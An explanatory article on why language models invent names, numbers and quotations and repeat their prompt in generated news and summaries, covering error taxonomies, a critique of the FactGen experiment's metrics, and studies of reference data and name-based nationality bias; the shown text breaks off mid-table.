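# Factual inconsistency in generated news and summaries: why models invent names and repeat the prompt, and how to measure and reduce it

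## What a conditioned generator does and what counts as an error

Language models summarise articles, answer questions from retrieved web pages and draft news stories. A model that writes from an input in this way is a *conditioned generator*, and readers expect its output to agree with that input. The *source* is the text that someone checks the output against. The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it writes, source and instruction together.

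Generated news and summaries often contain names, numbers and quotations that the source does not support, and they often repeat the words of the prompt. The usual term for unsupported content is *hallucination*. An invented example has three instances of it in one sentence.

> **Source:** A fire at a warehouse in Leeds injured three firefighters on Tuesday night. The fire service said it began in a store of batteries. All forty staff had already left.
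>
> **Output:** Forty firefighters were hurt on Tuesday when batteries caught fire at a Bradford warehouse, fire chief John Barker said.

The output reads like ordinary news copy, and a reader without the source would have no reason to doubt it.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard formula. For a prompt *x* and an output of *n* tokens it comes to

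$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on the prompt and on all the output so far.

A procedure called *decoding* uses the probabilities to pick each token. Suppose that after "batteries caught fire at a" the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.90 and "Bradford" 0.02. Decoding that always takes the likeliest token writes "Leeds". Decoding that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities writes "Bradford" about once in fifty attempts, and every later token then depends on a text containing "Bradford". Always taking the likeliest token can also introduce errors, because the formula does not distinguish a token that the source supports from one that merely fits the context. For example, news copy usually has a name after "fire chief", so the likeliest token may be an invention when the source gives no name.

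*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors arise because training fits a model to the distribution of language, and that they would arise even if the training text contained no false statements. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular birthday cannot tell the right date from a plausible wrong one. The paper rejects the explanation that models make errors because they write one word at a time and can start a sentence that they have no true way to finish. It notes that people also produce one word at a time, and its mathematical argument covers any model that learns a probability distribution over text.

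### The information gap

How much a model has to add depends on the task. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) sorts writing tasks by how the information in the output relates to the input. A summary compresses, and should contain only content from its input. A translation keeps all of the content and adds nothing. A story or a reply in a conversation creates, and may go beyond its input. To score an output, the paper estimates how far the input supports each token. It averages these estimates for summaries, so one unsupported name lowers the score, but adds them up for conversation, where an unsupported name does not lower the score.

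A news story written from a headline fits neither rule well, because it is as long as a created text but readers hold it to the standard of a summary.

CNN/DailyMail, a dataset that pairs news articles with short highlights, illustrates the difference in scale because researchers have used it in both directions. Summarisers write the highlight from the article. *Fact-Enhanced Synthetic News Generation* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to write the article from the highlight. The highlights averaged 56 tokens and the articles 790, though the researchers cut the longer articles to 300 words. In their second dataset, from the fact-checking site GossipCop, the claims averaged 30 words and the articles 250.

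The warehouse source is also thirty words long, and it contains everything a one-sentence summary of the fire needs. A 250-word article would need the firefighters' condition, the street, the building's owner and probably a quotation, and the source has none of these.

The *information gap* is the shortfall between the facts the output requires and those the source supplies. The missing content can come only from repetition, information stored in the model's parameters during training, or invention. Giving the model more documents narrows the gap by enlarging the source.

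Holtzman and colleagues give an example of both repetition and invention. They gave a language model the opening sentence of a report about young whales stranded on the West Australian coast since 2008. One continuation said strandings had risen by more than 50 per cent in the past year, then repeated the statement three more times. That figure isn't in the opening sentence, so this continuation contained an unsupported number as well as repetition. Another continuation introduced an "Australian Food Safety Authority" and 50,000 seabirds, sea mammals and seahorses swept into the sea. The human-written report went on to give poor nutrition as the cause and cite a researcher speaking at a veterinary conference in Perth, information the model lacked because it was given only the opening sentence.

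A model writing from memory is more accurate when the subject is well documented, but its accuracy falls as the text gets longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people, giving it only a name and a target length. They split each biography into *atomic claims*, statements of a single fact, and checked them against Wikipedia and, where that failed, against web search results. The sources supported 94.5% of the claims at 100 words and 90.5% at about 500 words.

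Three further experiments looked for the reason.

- When the researchers put false details into the first sentence, the sentences after it were as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%).
- When they placed more text ahead of a section on the person's career, that section stayed near 92.5%.
- When they asked for 400 words on a single part of a life, early or personal, accuracy was 82.5%. It rose to 85.4% when the 400 words covered both parts.

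Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses up its more reliable facts first and then falls back on less certain ones, an effect they call facts exhaustion. They tested only one model, and the drop is a few points, but its direction fits the idea of a gap, in which errors come from having to say more about one thing rather than from length itself.

News is a harder case than biography because it covers events that happen after a model's training ends. For a warehouse fire last Tuesday, the model can supply details typical of the fire stories it learned in training, but not what happened at this fire.

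Models also add details when they summarize, even though the source should supply everything a summary needs. *Generating News Headlines with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes an early model that received the sentence "72 people died when a truck plunged into a gorge on Friday" and wrote "72 killed in truck accident in Russia". The model made such additions mostly when decoding kept few candidate texts, because the candidate that ended before the made-up detail had already been discarded. In *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (2020), a stronger model wrote "in November" when its input, from an August article, gave only "this fall" as the date.

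An *extractive* summary consists of passages copied from the source, so it cannot contain additions of this sort. Copying the first sentence of the warehouse source, for example, cannot introduce Bradford. A badly chosen set of copied sentences can still mislead, however. An *abstractive* summary puts the content into new words. New wording is not an error in itself, since "hurt" means the same as "injured".

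### Faithful and factual

An output is *faithful* if the source supports it, and *factual* if it is true, whether or not the source mentions it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopt this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, and note that some researchers had treated the source as the fact, which makes the two terms equivalent.

A summary that repeats an error in its source is faithful but false. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the hypothetical example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that called water odourless would be factual but unfaithful to the passage.

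More often the output adds something the source doesn't mention. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example from a summary of an article about asylum quotas. The article refers only to "Mr Juncker", but the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct.

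One study labelled all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 one-sentence summaries that the model BART wrote of BBC articles. The source supported 68% of the items. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm or refute with a web search. The remaining 2% misused something from the source. About half of the unsupported items were therefore true.

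Researchers disagree about whether to accept the correct half of the additions. Cao and colleagues argue that true additions give readers useful background. Ji and colleagues agree, but report that most researchers remain wary because nobody can verify an addition from the source. For news, the wary view seems better, since an editor who has only the source cannot tell whether an added name is correct and has to look it up either way. Additions also go out of date, and the annotation scheme in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) has a separate category for unsupported statements that used to be true.

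### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Hallucinations also differ in how they relate to the source. An *intrinsic error* misstates or wrongly combines what the source contains. An *extrinsic error* adds something that the source neither states nor implies, though the addition may be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied these labels at scale to news summaries. The examples below apply them to the warehouse sentence.

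| Words in the output | What the source has | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Forty | Three injured firefighters; forty staff | Intrinsic |
| firefighters were hurt on Tuesday | Firefighters injured on Tuesday night | Faithful |
| when batteries caught fire | A fire that began in a store of batteries | Faithful |
| at a Bradford warehouse | A warehouse in Leeds | Borderline |
| fire chief John Barker said | "The fire service said", with no name or rank | Extrinsic |

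"Forty" is a number from the source attached to the wrong people. Cao and colleagues classify a number that belongs to a different event in the article as an intrinsic error. An intrinsic error need not involve a name or a number. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says a company exceeded analysts' expectations when the article says it missed them.

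The name John Barker is extrinsic because the source doesn't name anyone. Leeds may well have a fire chief called John Barker, in which case the name is factual but the sentence is still unfaithful to the source.

Bradford is harder to classify because it contradicts the source, which puts the fire in Leeds, but the name also comes from outside the source. Researchers have defined the boundary between the two labels in two ways, and Bradford's label depends on which definition they use.

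Some classify errors by how the claim relates to the source. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it. In their example, which is close to Bradford, the source dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. They label the error intrinsic even though 2021 appears nowhere in the passage. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) makes the same distinction, under which Bradford is intrinsic.

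Others classify errors by where the wrong material came from. In *GO FIGURE* (2020), an intrinsic entity error misuses a name from the source, and an extrinsic one uses a name absent from the source. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) also counts an error as extrinsic if it contains information absent from the article. In one of its examples, "homegrown players" in a football story becomes "foreign players". This reverses the article's meaning, and *BUMP* labels it extrinsic because "foreign" does not appear in the article. By this rule, Bradford is also an extrinsic error.

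Both rules are valid, but they serve different purposes. An editor can use the first to judge whether the source alone is enough to refute the claim. The second hints at the cause, since a misplaced "forty" suggests that the model muddled the source and "Bradford" suggests material from elsewhere. Anyone counting errors has to choose a rule beforehand and still apply the labels carefully. When Ma and colleagues asked annotators to write errors of a specified type, 16% of the results were of another type. One frequent mistake was to write an "extrinsic" error using a word that was in the article.

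### Wider uses of the word

*Hallucination* is now also applied to text generated without a source. Liu and colleagues trace the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence, through summarisation to general-purpose chatbots, where it often means any fluent falsehood. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use it for content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis.

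The meanings of the two labels have shifted with it. For Kalai and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality, so the name John Barker would count only if it were false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the input, including output the input does not support. Under the *HalluLens* definitions, the name could be either type.

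Liu and colleagues propose a way to compare such definitions. They argue that each one assumes a reference that determines what is true, a view of how much of that reference is available to the model, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its atomic claims is false according to that reference and rule. For a summary, the reference is the article, and outside knowledge does not override it. Claims can also be labelled "unknown", and Liu and colleagues advise against automatically counting these as hallucinations.

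That advice changes the number of hallucinations counted in the warehouse sentence. The sentence has three if a hallucination is any content that the source does not support, which is the definition best suited to summaries and news. If only false claims count, it has two, "forty" and "Bradford". Barker is then left out because the source doesn't show whether the name is false, unless the rule treats the article as a complete account of the fire. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) likewise notes that the choice of definition directly shapes what benchmarks measure.

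## News written from a one-sentence claim

FactGen is a model that writes a news article from a claim of a sentence or two. Shu and colleagues built it in 2020 to learn how convincing machine-written disinformation could become and how to detect it. It uses OpenAI's GPT-2, which is far weaker than current language models, so its scores are now of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it shows a model both inventing details and repeating its prompt, and tests a separate remedy for each.

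Shu and colleagues attribute repetition to the gap in information between a short claim and the full article. In the GossipCop data, claims are about 30 words long and articles about 250, and a model that learns only from such pairs tends to repeat sentences.

### One claim, four articles

In the printed example, four models wrote articles from a claim that condenses *Iran Nuke Deal Gets the Job Done*, a CNN opinion piece by Klass (2015). Klass defended the framework agreement that Iran had just reached with the United States and other countries. The claim mentions the agreement, its opponents' doubts, the uranium stockpile, centrifuges and inspections, and ends with a call to judge the agreement "on merits, not disinformation".

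GPT-2 kept repeating words from the claim. It wrote that Iran's nuclear program "does not have a single day's notice of a nuclear crisis", then repeated the clause with "nuclear weapon program" at the end. It also described an agreement that permanently allows the program "at all levels", which contradicts the limits Klass described. PPLM, a method for steering GPT-2 towards a chosen topic, twice called the deal "a good first step".

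Grover, a model trained on news articles, had the opposite problem. Its article mentioned traitors, an air cannon, a self-published book and someone "erasing himself from IMDB". Shu and colleagues note that the article contained many additional facts, none related to the nuclear agreement.

FactGen's article opened with "billionaire businessman fichard klass", who had supposedly run a world bank and been governor of Iraq. The name looks like a garbled copy of Richard Klass, a real person who was a board member of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy group in Washington. The bank and the governorship appear to be invented. Shu and colleagues print only part of the claim, so Klass's name may have been in the omitted words or in the extra sentences that FactGen retrieves.

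The same article contains an intrinsic error, in which the "nukes" rather than the agreement would cut the uranium stockpile. It also describes opponents who hope to persuade Britain to develop nuclear weapons, which Britain has had since the 1950s. Shu and colleagues think the material on Iraq and Britain adds context that makes the article more convincing. That view is reasonable for a study of persuasive disinformation, but an editor would have to cut all of that material.

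### How FactGen works

FactGen adds three parts to GPT-2. The first, *pseudo-self-attention*, feeds the claim into the model.

GPT-2 chooses each token using a calculation called attention. At the current position, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for each token so far. A function called softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one. The network then uses these weights to average a third set of lists, called values.

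The simplest way to give GPT-2 a claim is to put it in front of the article. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, however, so its representation of an early word in the claim takes no account of the later ones. Shu and colleagues therefore added an encoder, a separate network that reads the whole claim in both directions. They connected it by a method from Ziegler, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoder-Agnostic Adaptation for Conditional Language Generation*, which stacks the encoder's keys and values with those of the article:

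$$\text{output}=\sum_{j\in Y\cup X\cup F} w_j\,v_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\in Y\cup X\cup F}e^{\,q\cdot k_m}}$$

Here *q* is the query at the current position, and $k_j$, $v_j$ and $w_j$ are the key, value and weight of token *j*. *Y* is the article so far, *X* the claim and *F* a set of retrieved sentences. GPT-2 in effect processes the claim as text it has already generated. Most of the pretrained network keeps its structure, so training disturbs it less. Ziegler and colleagues tested the method on film reviews that had to be positive or negative. A classifier found the requested sentiment in 92.3% of the reviews, compared with 88.8% when a new attention layer carried the input and 72.7% when the input entered after the pretrained layers.

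The second part, the *fact retriever*, supplies the sentences in *F*. It picks the ten articles whose vocabulary is closest to the claim's, giving more weight to rare words. It then uses BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as a list of numbers, to select the five sentences from those articles that are closest in meaning to the claim.

The retriever searches the other articles in the training data, so the sentences it finds usually describe other events. Given a claim about the warehouse fire in Leeds, it would find sentences about fires elsewhere, and an accurate casualty figure from one of those would be wrong for Leeds. This kind of retrieval makes the article longer but doesn't supply the missing facts. Present-day systems can instead search for pages about the event itself.

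The third part, the *claim reconstructor*, is meant to keep the article on topic. It hides each token of the claim with a probability of one half, then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones and a single average of GPT-2's internal states over the whole article. An off-topic article does little to improve these predictions.

Training minimises one quantity, the loss:

$$L=L_{CLL}+\lambda\,L_{MLL}$$

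$$L_{CLL}=-\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1};X,F)$$

$$L_{MLL}=-\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{hidden}}\log P(x\mid X_{\text{visible}},h_Y)$$

$L_{CLL}$ is the ordinary loss of a language model, and falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the words of the human-written article. $L_{MLL}$ falls as the reconstructor gets better at recovering the hidden words. Here $h_Y$ stands for the averaged states. If "Leeds" is hidden and the reconstructor gives it a probability of 0.8, that word adds 0.22 to the sum, compared with 2.30 at a probability of 0.1. λ sets the weight given to reconstruction.

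$L_{MLL}$ depends on whether someone could guess the claim's words from the article, not on whether the article supports the claim. An average over the whole text also preserves little about who did what. The Iran article, for example, contains the stockpile, the inspections, the merits and the disinformation, but they are attached to the wrong subject.

### Adding names and staying on the claim

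Shu and colleagues scored the output with two measures of their own choosing. *Richness* is the number of distinct named entities in an article, as found by a software library called spaCy. *Consistency* is the share of articles that a classifier labels as agreeing with their claim. Two annotators also rated 100 samples from 1 to 3. Removing the parts one at a time gave these results on CNN/DailyMail:

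| Version | Richness | Consistency | Annotators: richness | Annotators: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FactGen | 16.8 | 0.76 | 2.28 | 2.12 |
| Without the reconstructor | 17.7 | 0.73 | 2.31 | 2.09 |
| Without the retriever | 11.7 | 0.75 | 2.28 | 2.03 |
| Without either | 12.9 | 0.73 | 2.19 | 2.03 |

The reconstructor reduces the number of names by about one per article and raises consistency by three points. Shu and colleagues see this as a conflict between the two added parts, and the effect of λ supports their view. They tried five values of λ from 0.001 to 10, and richness fell sharply as λ rose because the model wrote only about what was already in the claim. The smallest value gave the best result on every automatic score, including consistency, which reconstruction was meant to improve.

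The retriever accounts for nearly all the gain in richness, about five names per article, and the extra names did not lower the consistency score. The retriever may have chosen remarkably well, but the way the score works makes it more likely that unsupported additions do not affect it.

### What richness counts

The count of distinct names comes from work on generating fiction, where invented names are desirable. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2019), in *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation*, wanted their model to produce new names for characters and places, as human storytellers do.

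An invented name is an error in news, but it still raises the count of names. A report of the warehouse fire that invents "Fire chief John Barker" scores higher than a faithful one. Confusing Leeds with Bradford doesn't change the score, because a wrong name counts as much as a correct one.

A high count of names can also mean that a text is incoherent. In *Towards Coherent and Consistent Use of Entities in Narrative Generation* (2022), stories generated from a dataset rich in names contained many more distinct entities than the human versions, and mentioned each one far less often. The models kept introducing new, irrelevant characters. In a second dataset, where the entities were mostly common phrases such as "the soldier", generated stories had fewer distinct entities than human ones. The right number of names therefore depends on the material.

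A count within one article also doesn't show whether a model gives the same stock name to different people across many articles. Models still reuse names this way in fiction, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compares eight strategies for dealing with the problem, including a ban on the model's 20 most frequent names.

### What consistency counts

Shu and colleagues measured consistency with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which they trained on data from the Fake News Challenge. This 2017 competition was in *stance detection*, the task of deciding whether an article agrees with a headline, disagrees with it, merely discusses it or is unrelated. Slovikovskaya (2019), in *Transfer Learning from Transformers to Fake News Challenge Stance Detection (FNC-1) Task*, gives an example of each label for a headline about the singer Robert Plant ripping up an $800 million contract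 for a Led Zeppelin reunion. The text labelled "agree" says that he turned down £500 million to re-form the group. It doesn't mention a contract, so a text can be labelled "agree" without supporting everything in the headline.

Their classifier was 93% accurate on the competition's test set, but a classifier that missed every "agree" pair and got everything else right would still score 92.5%. *Taking a Stance on Fake News* (Dulhanty, Deglint and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 7.5% of the test pairs agree, while 72.2% are unrelated. The unrelated pairs are easy to spot because the organisers made them by randomly matching headlines with articles on other topics.

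That is an extreme case, but one of the leading 2017 systems partly resembled it. *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* (2017) reports 88.5% accuracy overall but 44% on the pairs that agree. The system labelled most of the pairs it missed "discuss". RoBERTa is a stronger model and probably does better. Shu and colleagues give no separate figure for "agree", although it is the only label their measure uses.

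Repetition may also raise the consistency score. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (2018) found that the top systems relied mostly on words shared by the headline and article. If RoBERTa still relies partly on shared words, an article that repeats its claim would look consistent for that reason alone. Since invented details raise the richness score, a model could do well on both measures by inventing details and repeating the claim.

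A more basic problem is that consistency measures whether the article supports the claim, while faithfulness depends on whether the source supports the article. If an article agrees with its claim in the first sentence and invents everything after that, the classifier may still label it "agree". This would explain why five extra names per article made no difference.

The claim itself may also be false, since the GossipCop data include false stories, and a model that expands a false rumour convincingly still gets full marks.

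### The comparison with other models

Here are the main results for FactGen and five other models. CopyTransformer and ConvSeq2seq are smaller networks trained from scratch. Shu and colleagues report two figures for FactGen's richness on CNN/DailyMail, and the one here is slightly lower than the one in the earlier table.

| Model | GossipCop: richness | GossipCop: consistency | CNN/DailyMail: richness | CNN/DailyMail: consistency | CNN/DailyMail: annotators' consistency |
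|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyTransformer | 11.0 | 0.04 | 9.5 | 0.66 | 1.89 |
| ConvSeq2seq | 5.9 | 0.09 | 9.5 | 0.44 | 2.00 |
| PPLM | 12.5 | 0.67 | 13.1 | 0.68 | 1.96 |
| GPT-2 | 13.4 | 0.35 | 13.5 | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| Grover | 15.7 | 0.56 | 15.3 | 0.72 | 1.78 |
| FactGen | 14.5 | 0.80 | 16.6 | 0.76 | 2.12 |

In Shu and colleagues' table, FactGen scores 0.80 for consistency on GossipCop, 19% higher than the best baseline, PPLM, at 0.67. They report the improvement over the best baseline as 42%, but that roughly matches the gain over Grover, which scores 0.56. The version published in 2021 repeats the 42% figure.

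FactGen still ranks first on consistency in both datasets, but it falls behind Grover on richness on GossipCop. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the collection that the retriever searches, which is 7,331 articles for GossipCop and 278,408 for CNN/DailyMail.

The annotators also put FactGen first for consistency, but they ranked the other five models in nearly the opposite order to the classifier. On CNN/DailyMail, the classifier scored Grover highest of the five and ConvSeq2seq lowest, while the annotators did the reverse. Similarly, removing the retriever cut the automatic count of names from 16.8 to 11.7 but left the annotators' richness rating unchanged at 2.28.

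The annotators hardly agreed with each other, so their ratings are weak evidence. The correlation between their scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none, was 0.14 for fluency, 0.21 for consistency and for trustworthiness, and 0.26 for richness. Even at 0.26, one annotator's scores account for only about 7% of the variation in the other's. FactGen's lead over the next model on consistency, 2.12 against 2.00, is too small to rely on when the ratings are this noisy.

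The problem may lie partly in the questions, which were very broad. For richness, the annotators had to say whether the text provided "extra information not listed in the input claim", so false details such as the invented governorship of Iraq would count. For consistency, they had to judge a whole article at once and were not told to mark the passages that were wrong.

BLEU, the automatic fluency score, has a similar weakness. It counts short runs of words that the output shares with the human-written article. FactGen without its retriever had the best BLEU score of any version, 5.1, but annotators gave it the worst fluency rating, 1.93.

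### Grover and later models

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a language model built to study the threat from machine-written propaganda. Grover has the same design as GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and was trained on 120 gigabytes of news published between December 2016 and March 2019. It can write the body of an article from the headline, website, date and authors, or generate any one of these parts from the others.

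Human raters trusted propaganda more after Grover had rewritten it, with the average score rising from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. For this score, raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which Zellers and colleagues say emphasises style. But Grover's versions matched their headlines less well than the human-written propaganda did, scoring 2.64 against 2.85. A model can evidently improve an article's style while making it match the headline less closely.

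Current models write far more coherent articles from a claim than earlier ones did, though they sometimes refuse to write one or disagree with the claim. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, generated several thousand false articles to test fake-news detectors. They started from claims on the fact-checking site Snopes, often with background material attached, and mostly used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The articles were typically about 450 words long. To check for repetition, the researchers measured the share of each article taken up by its most common word and found no notable outliers. This suggests that few articles repeat the same words in a loop, but the measure would miss an article that repeats a point in different words.

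Two researchers reviewed 480 of the first drafts in the collection and found behaviour that the FactGen experiment had no way to score. The model refused to write false content in 7 cases, pointed out that the story was fictional in 7, and corrected the false statement it was supposed to expand in 17. Shu and colleagues' measure would count an article that corrects its claim as inconsistent, because the article disagrees with the claim. The collection does not show how often current models invent things unprompted, since many of the instructions asked for invented details.

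## Why names, numbers and quotations are invented

The fire chief's name in the warehouse sentence could have more than one cause. The model may have learned from summaries that add names, the words "fire chief" may have made a name likely to come next, or training may have rewarded guessing. Lamba and colleagues note that faults in the data, training and generation can compound one another.

Some of the evidence for these causes comes from *interventions*, in which researchers change one thing, such as a name in the source or a value inside the network, and see whether the output changes. The rest consists of *correlations*, which show only that two things occur together, so something else may explain both.

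### Training summaries that go beyond their articles

Many summarisers learn from articles paired with *reference summaries* written by people. Training raises the probability of every word in the reference, whether or not the article supports it. If the references contain facts that the articles lack, the model learns to add facts.

XSum, a widely used dataset, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the sentence that the journalist wrote to introduce the article, and the model has to summarise the rest. Reporters often don't repeat a full name or date that they gave in the introduction, so the summary can contain details that are missing from the text the model is given.

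Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the BBC journalist and four by models. Three of the models were not pretrained. PTGEN is a recurrent network that can copy words from the article, TConvS2S is a convolutional network that also uses the article's topics, and TranS2S is a transformer, the design behind current language models. The fourth, BertS2S, has the same design as TranS2S but starts from BERT's pretrained weights.

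Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries beside its article and marked any words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the machines' hallucinated summaries were true. The percentages below are shares of each system's 500 summaries.

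| Writer | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either | Extrinsic but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

Each system hallucinated in more than 70% of its summaries, and 76.9% of the journalists' sentences also contained a hallucination. The journalists added unsupported material more often than any of the systems did. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these additions were true.

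Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations, which are details a model adds that are not in the source article, were wrong. Their table gives 94% for the four systems together and just under 90% for BertS2S. The models had learned to add background as journalists do, but without the journalists' knowledge.

The 90% figure depends on a strict rule. A summary passed only if all three annotators judged all of it true, so one false name was enough to fail a summary that also added a correct date. This partly explains why the earlier item-by-item count found about half of BART's additions true. BART is also a stronger model than these four.

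In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined 500 reference sentences written by journalists. They found an unsupported name or other entity in 35.9% of the sentences and an unsupported number in 18.2%.

The similar rates for journalists and machines are only a correlation. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the cause by training BART on different datasets. The model invented fewer nationalities, the only kind of error they measured, when it was trained on summaries from CNN/DailyMail or the *New York Times* instead of XSum. Those summaries also copy more from their articles, so cleaner references may not be the only reason.

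References explain intrinsic errors less well. Only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences contained one, compared with 17% to 20% of the models' summaries, so the models must introduce most of these errors.

An engineer can check for this cause without running the model by comparing a sample of the training summaries with their articles. If unsupported names are about as common in those summaries as in the model's output, the data needs cleaning first. A newsroom that fine-tunes a current model on its own introductions would recreate XSum's problem. To an editor, the details a model adds look like the background in a news introduction. One BART summary in Chen and colleagues' collection gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, which is correct but was not in the article.

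### Phrases that call for a name

News prose has slots where a name, a number or a quotation nearly always comes next. Suppose a summariser has read the warehouse source and has written "A fire at a Leeds warehouse injured three people, fire chief". These are invented probabilities for the next token, with the source in the prompt and without it:

| Next token | p(token \| source and text so far) | p(token \| text so far) |
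|---|---|---|
| John | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| David | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| any other first name | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| said | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| anything else | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Given the source, the model assigns first names a total probability of 0.85, but no more than 0.12 to any one name. It is very likely to write a name but has almost no basis for choosing one. Always taking the most likely token gives "John", while sampling from these probabilities gives a different first name nearly three-quarters of the time. The surname is also a guess. If "Barker" has a probability of 0.02 after "John", then 0.24% of sampled drafts would name John Barker.

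The two columns are almost the same because the source doesn't name a fire chief. If it had named one as Amira Nazari, "Amira" might have a probability of 0.90 with the source and 0.0001 without it. A log ratio expresses the difference:

$$s(w)=\log\frac{p(w\mid \text{source and text so far})}{p(w\mid \text{text so far})}$$

"Amira" would score about 9.1 and "John" scores 0. A score near zero means that the source did not make the word more likely. That is normal for "the", but a warning sign for a name, date or figure. The score misses muddled facts, such as "forty" in the warehouse sentence, which would score high because the number is in the source.

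The error started when the model wrote "fire chief", because it is awkward not to give a name after that. The source supports "the fire service said", which needs no name, and a human reporter who didn't have the name would choose a phrase like that. Slots therefore explain what form an invention takes better than they explain why a model writes a phrase that calls for a detail it doesn't have.

After an opening quotation mark, the model has to supply a dozen or more words, which is longer than most names or numbers. If the source has no quotation, the model can write a generic one, such as a sentence about crews working hard to control the blaze, which would fit almost any fire.

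*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) made this kind of comparison with real summarisers. It compared the full model's predictions with those of a summarisation model and a plain language model, neither of which was given the article. On CNN/DailyMail, some predictions closely matched the plain language model's, and the researchers concluded that the language model had probably memorised certain articles and their summaries. On XSum, they traced some word pairs to the summarisation training data, where those pairs were very common. Removing the article is an intervention that shows which words the model would have written anyway, but not whether those words are wrong.

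Invented experts in the news look much like names filled into a template. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, described several on the technology site Techdirt. Over two months, News-USA Today (not *USA Today*) had quoted five EFF experts who do not exist: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. One of the stories was about police cameras, a natural subject for EFF, but another was about a family's appeal for a son missing in Japan. After EFF tried to contact the site, it published a story quoting the group's executive director, "Jared Cohen", who does not exist either.

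In each case the organisation is real but the person doesn't exist, as one would expect if a model had filled in the name. But Richman doesn't know how the site produced its articles, and a person could have made up the names. Newspapers have also printed fabricated quotations.

An editor should be suspicious when a story gives a specific name to someone in a generic role and quotes them saying something that would suit any similar story. Searching the source for the name or the exact words of the quotation quickly shows whether the model invented them. An engineer can compute the two probabilities, or run the prompt several times with random sampling. A name that changes from draft to draft probably doesn't come from the source.

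### Associations that override the source

A model can also write a wrong detail even when the source gives the right one. Ladhak and colleagues tested this with the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, covering 15 nationalities. Each paragraph stated the person's nationality. The researchers changed only the person's name, replacing it with one from another country.

In one biography, the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name was replaced with Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described him as a former athlete from France and listed his French titles, but BART's summary included the claim that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

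The researchers counted how often a summary gave the nationality that went with the new name. They compared BART with PEGASUS, another summariser trained on XSum. In a separate test, they gave the underlying pretrained models only a name and asked them to fill in the country of citizenship.

| Origin of the new name | BART: wrong nationality in summary | BART: country guessed from name | PEGASUS: wrong nationality in summary | PEGASUS: country guessed from name |
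|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.6% | 12.3% |
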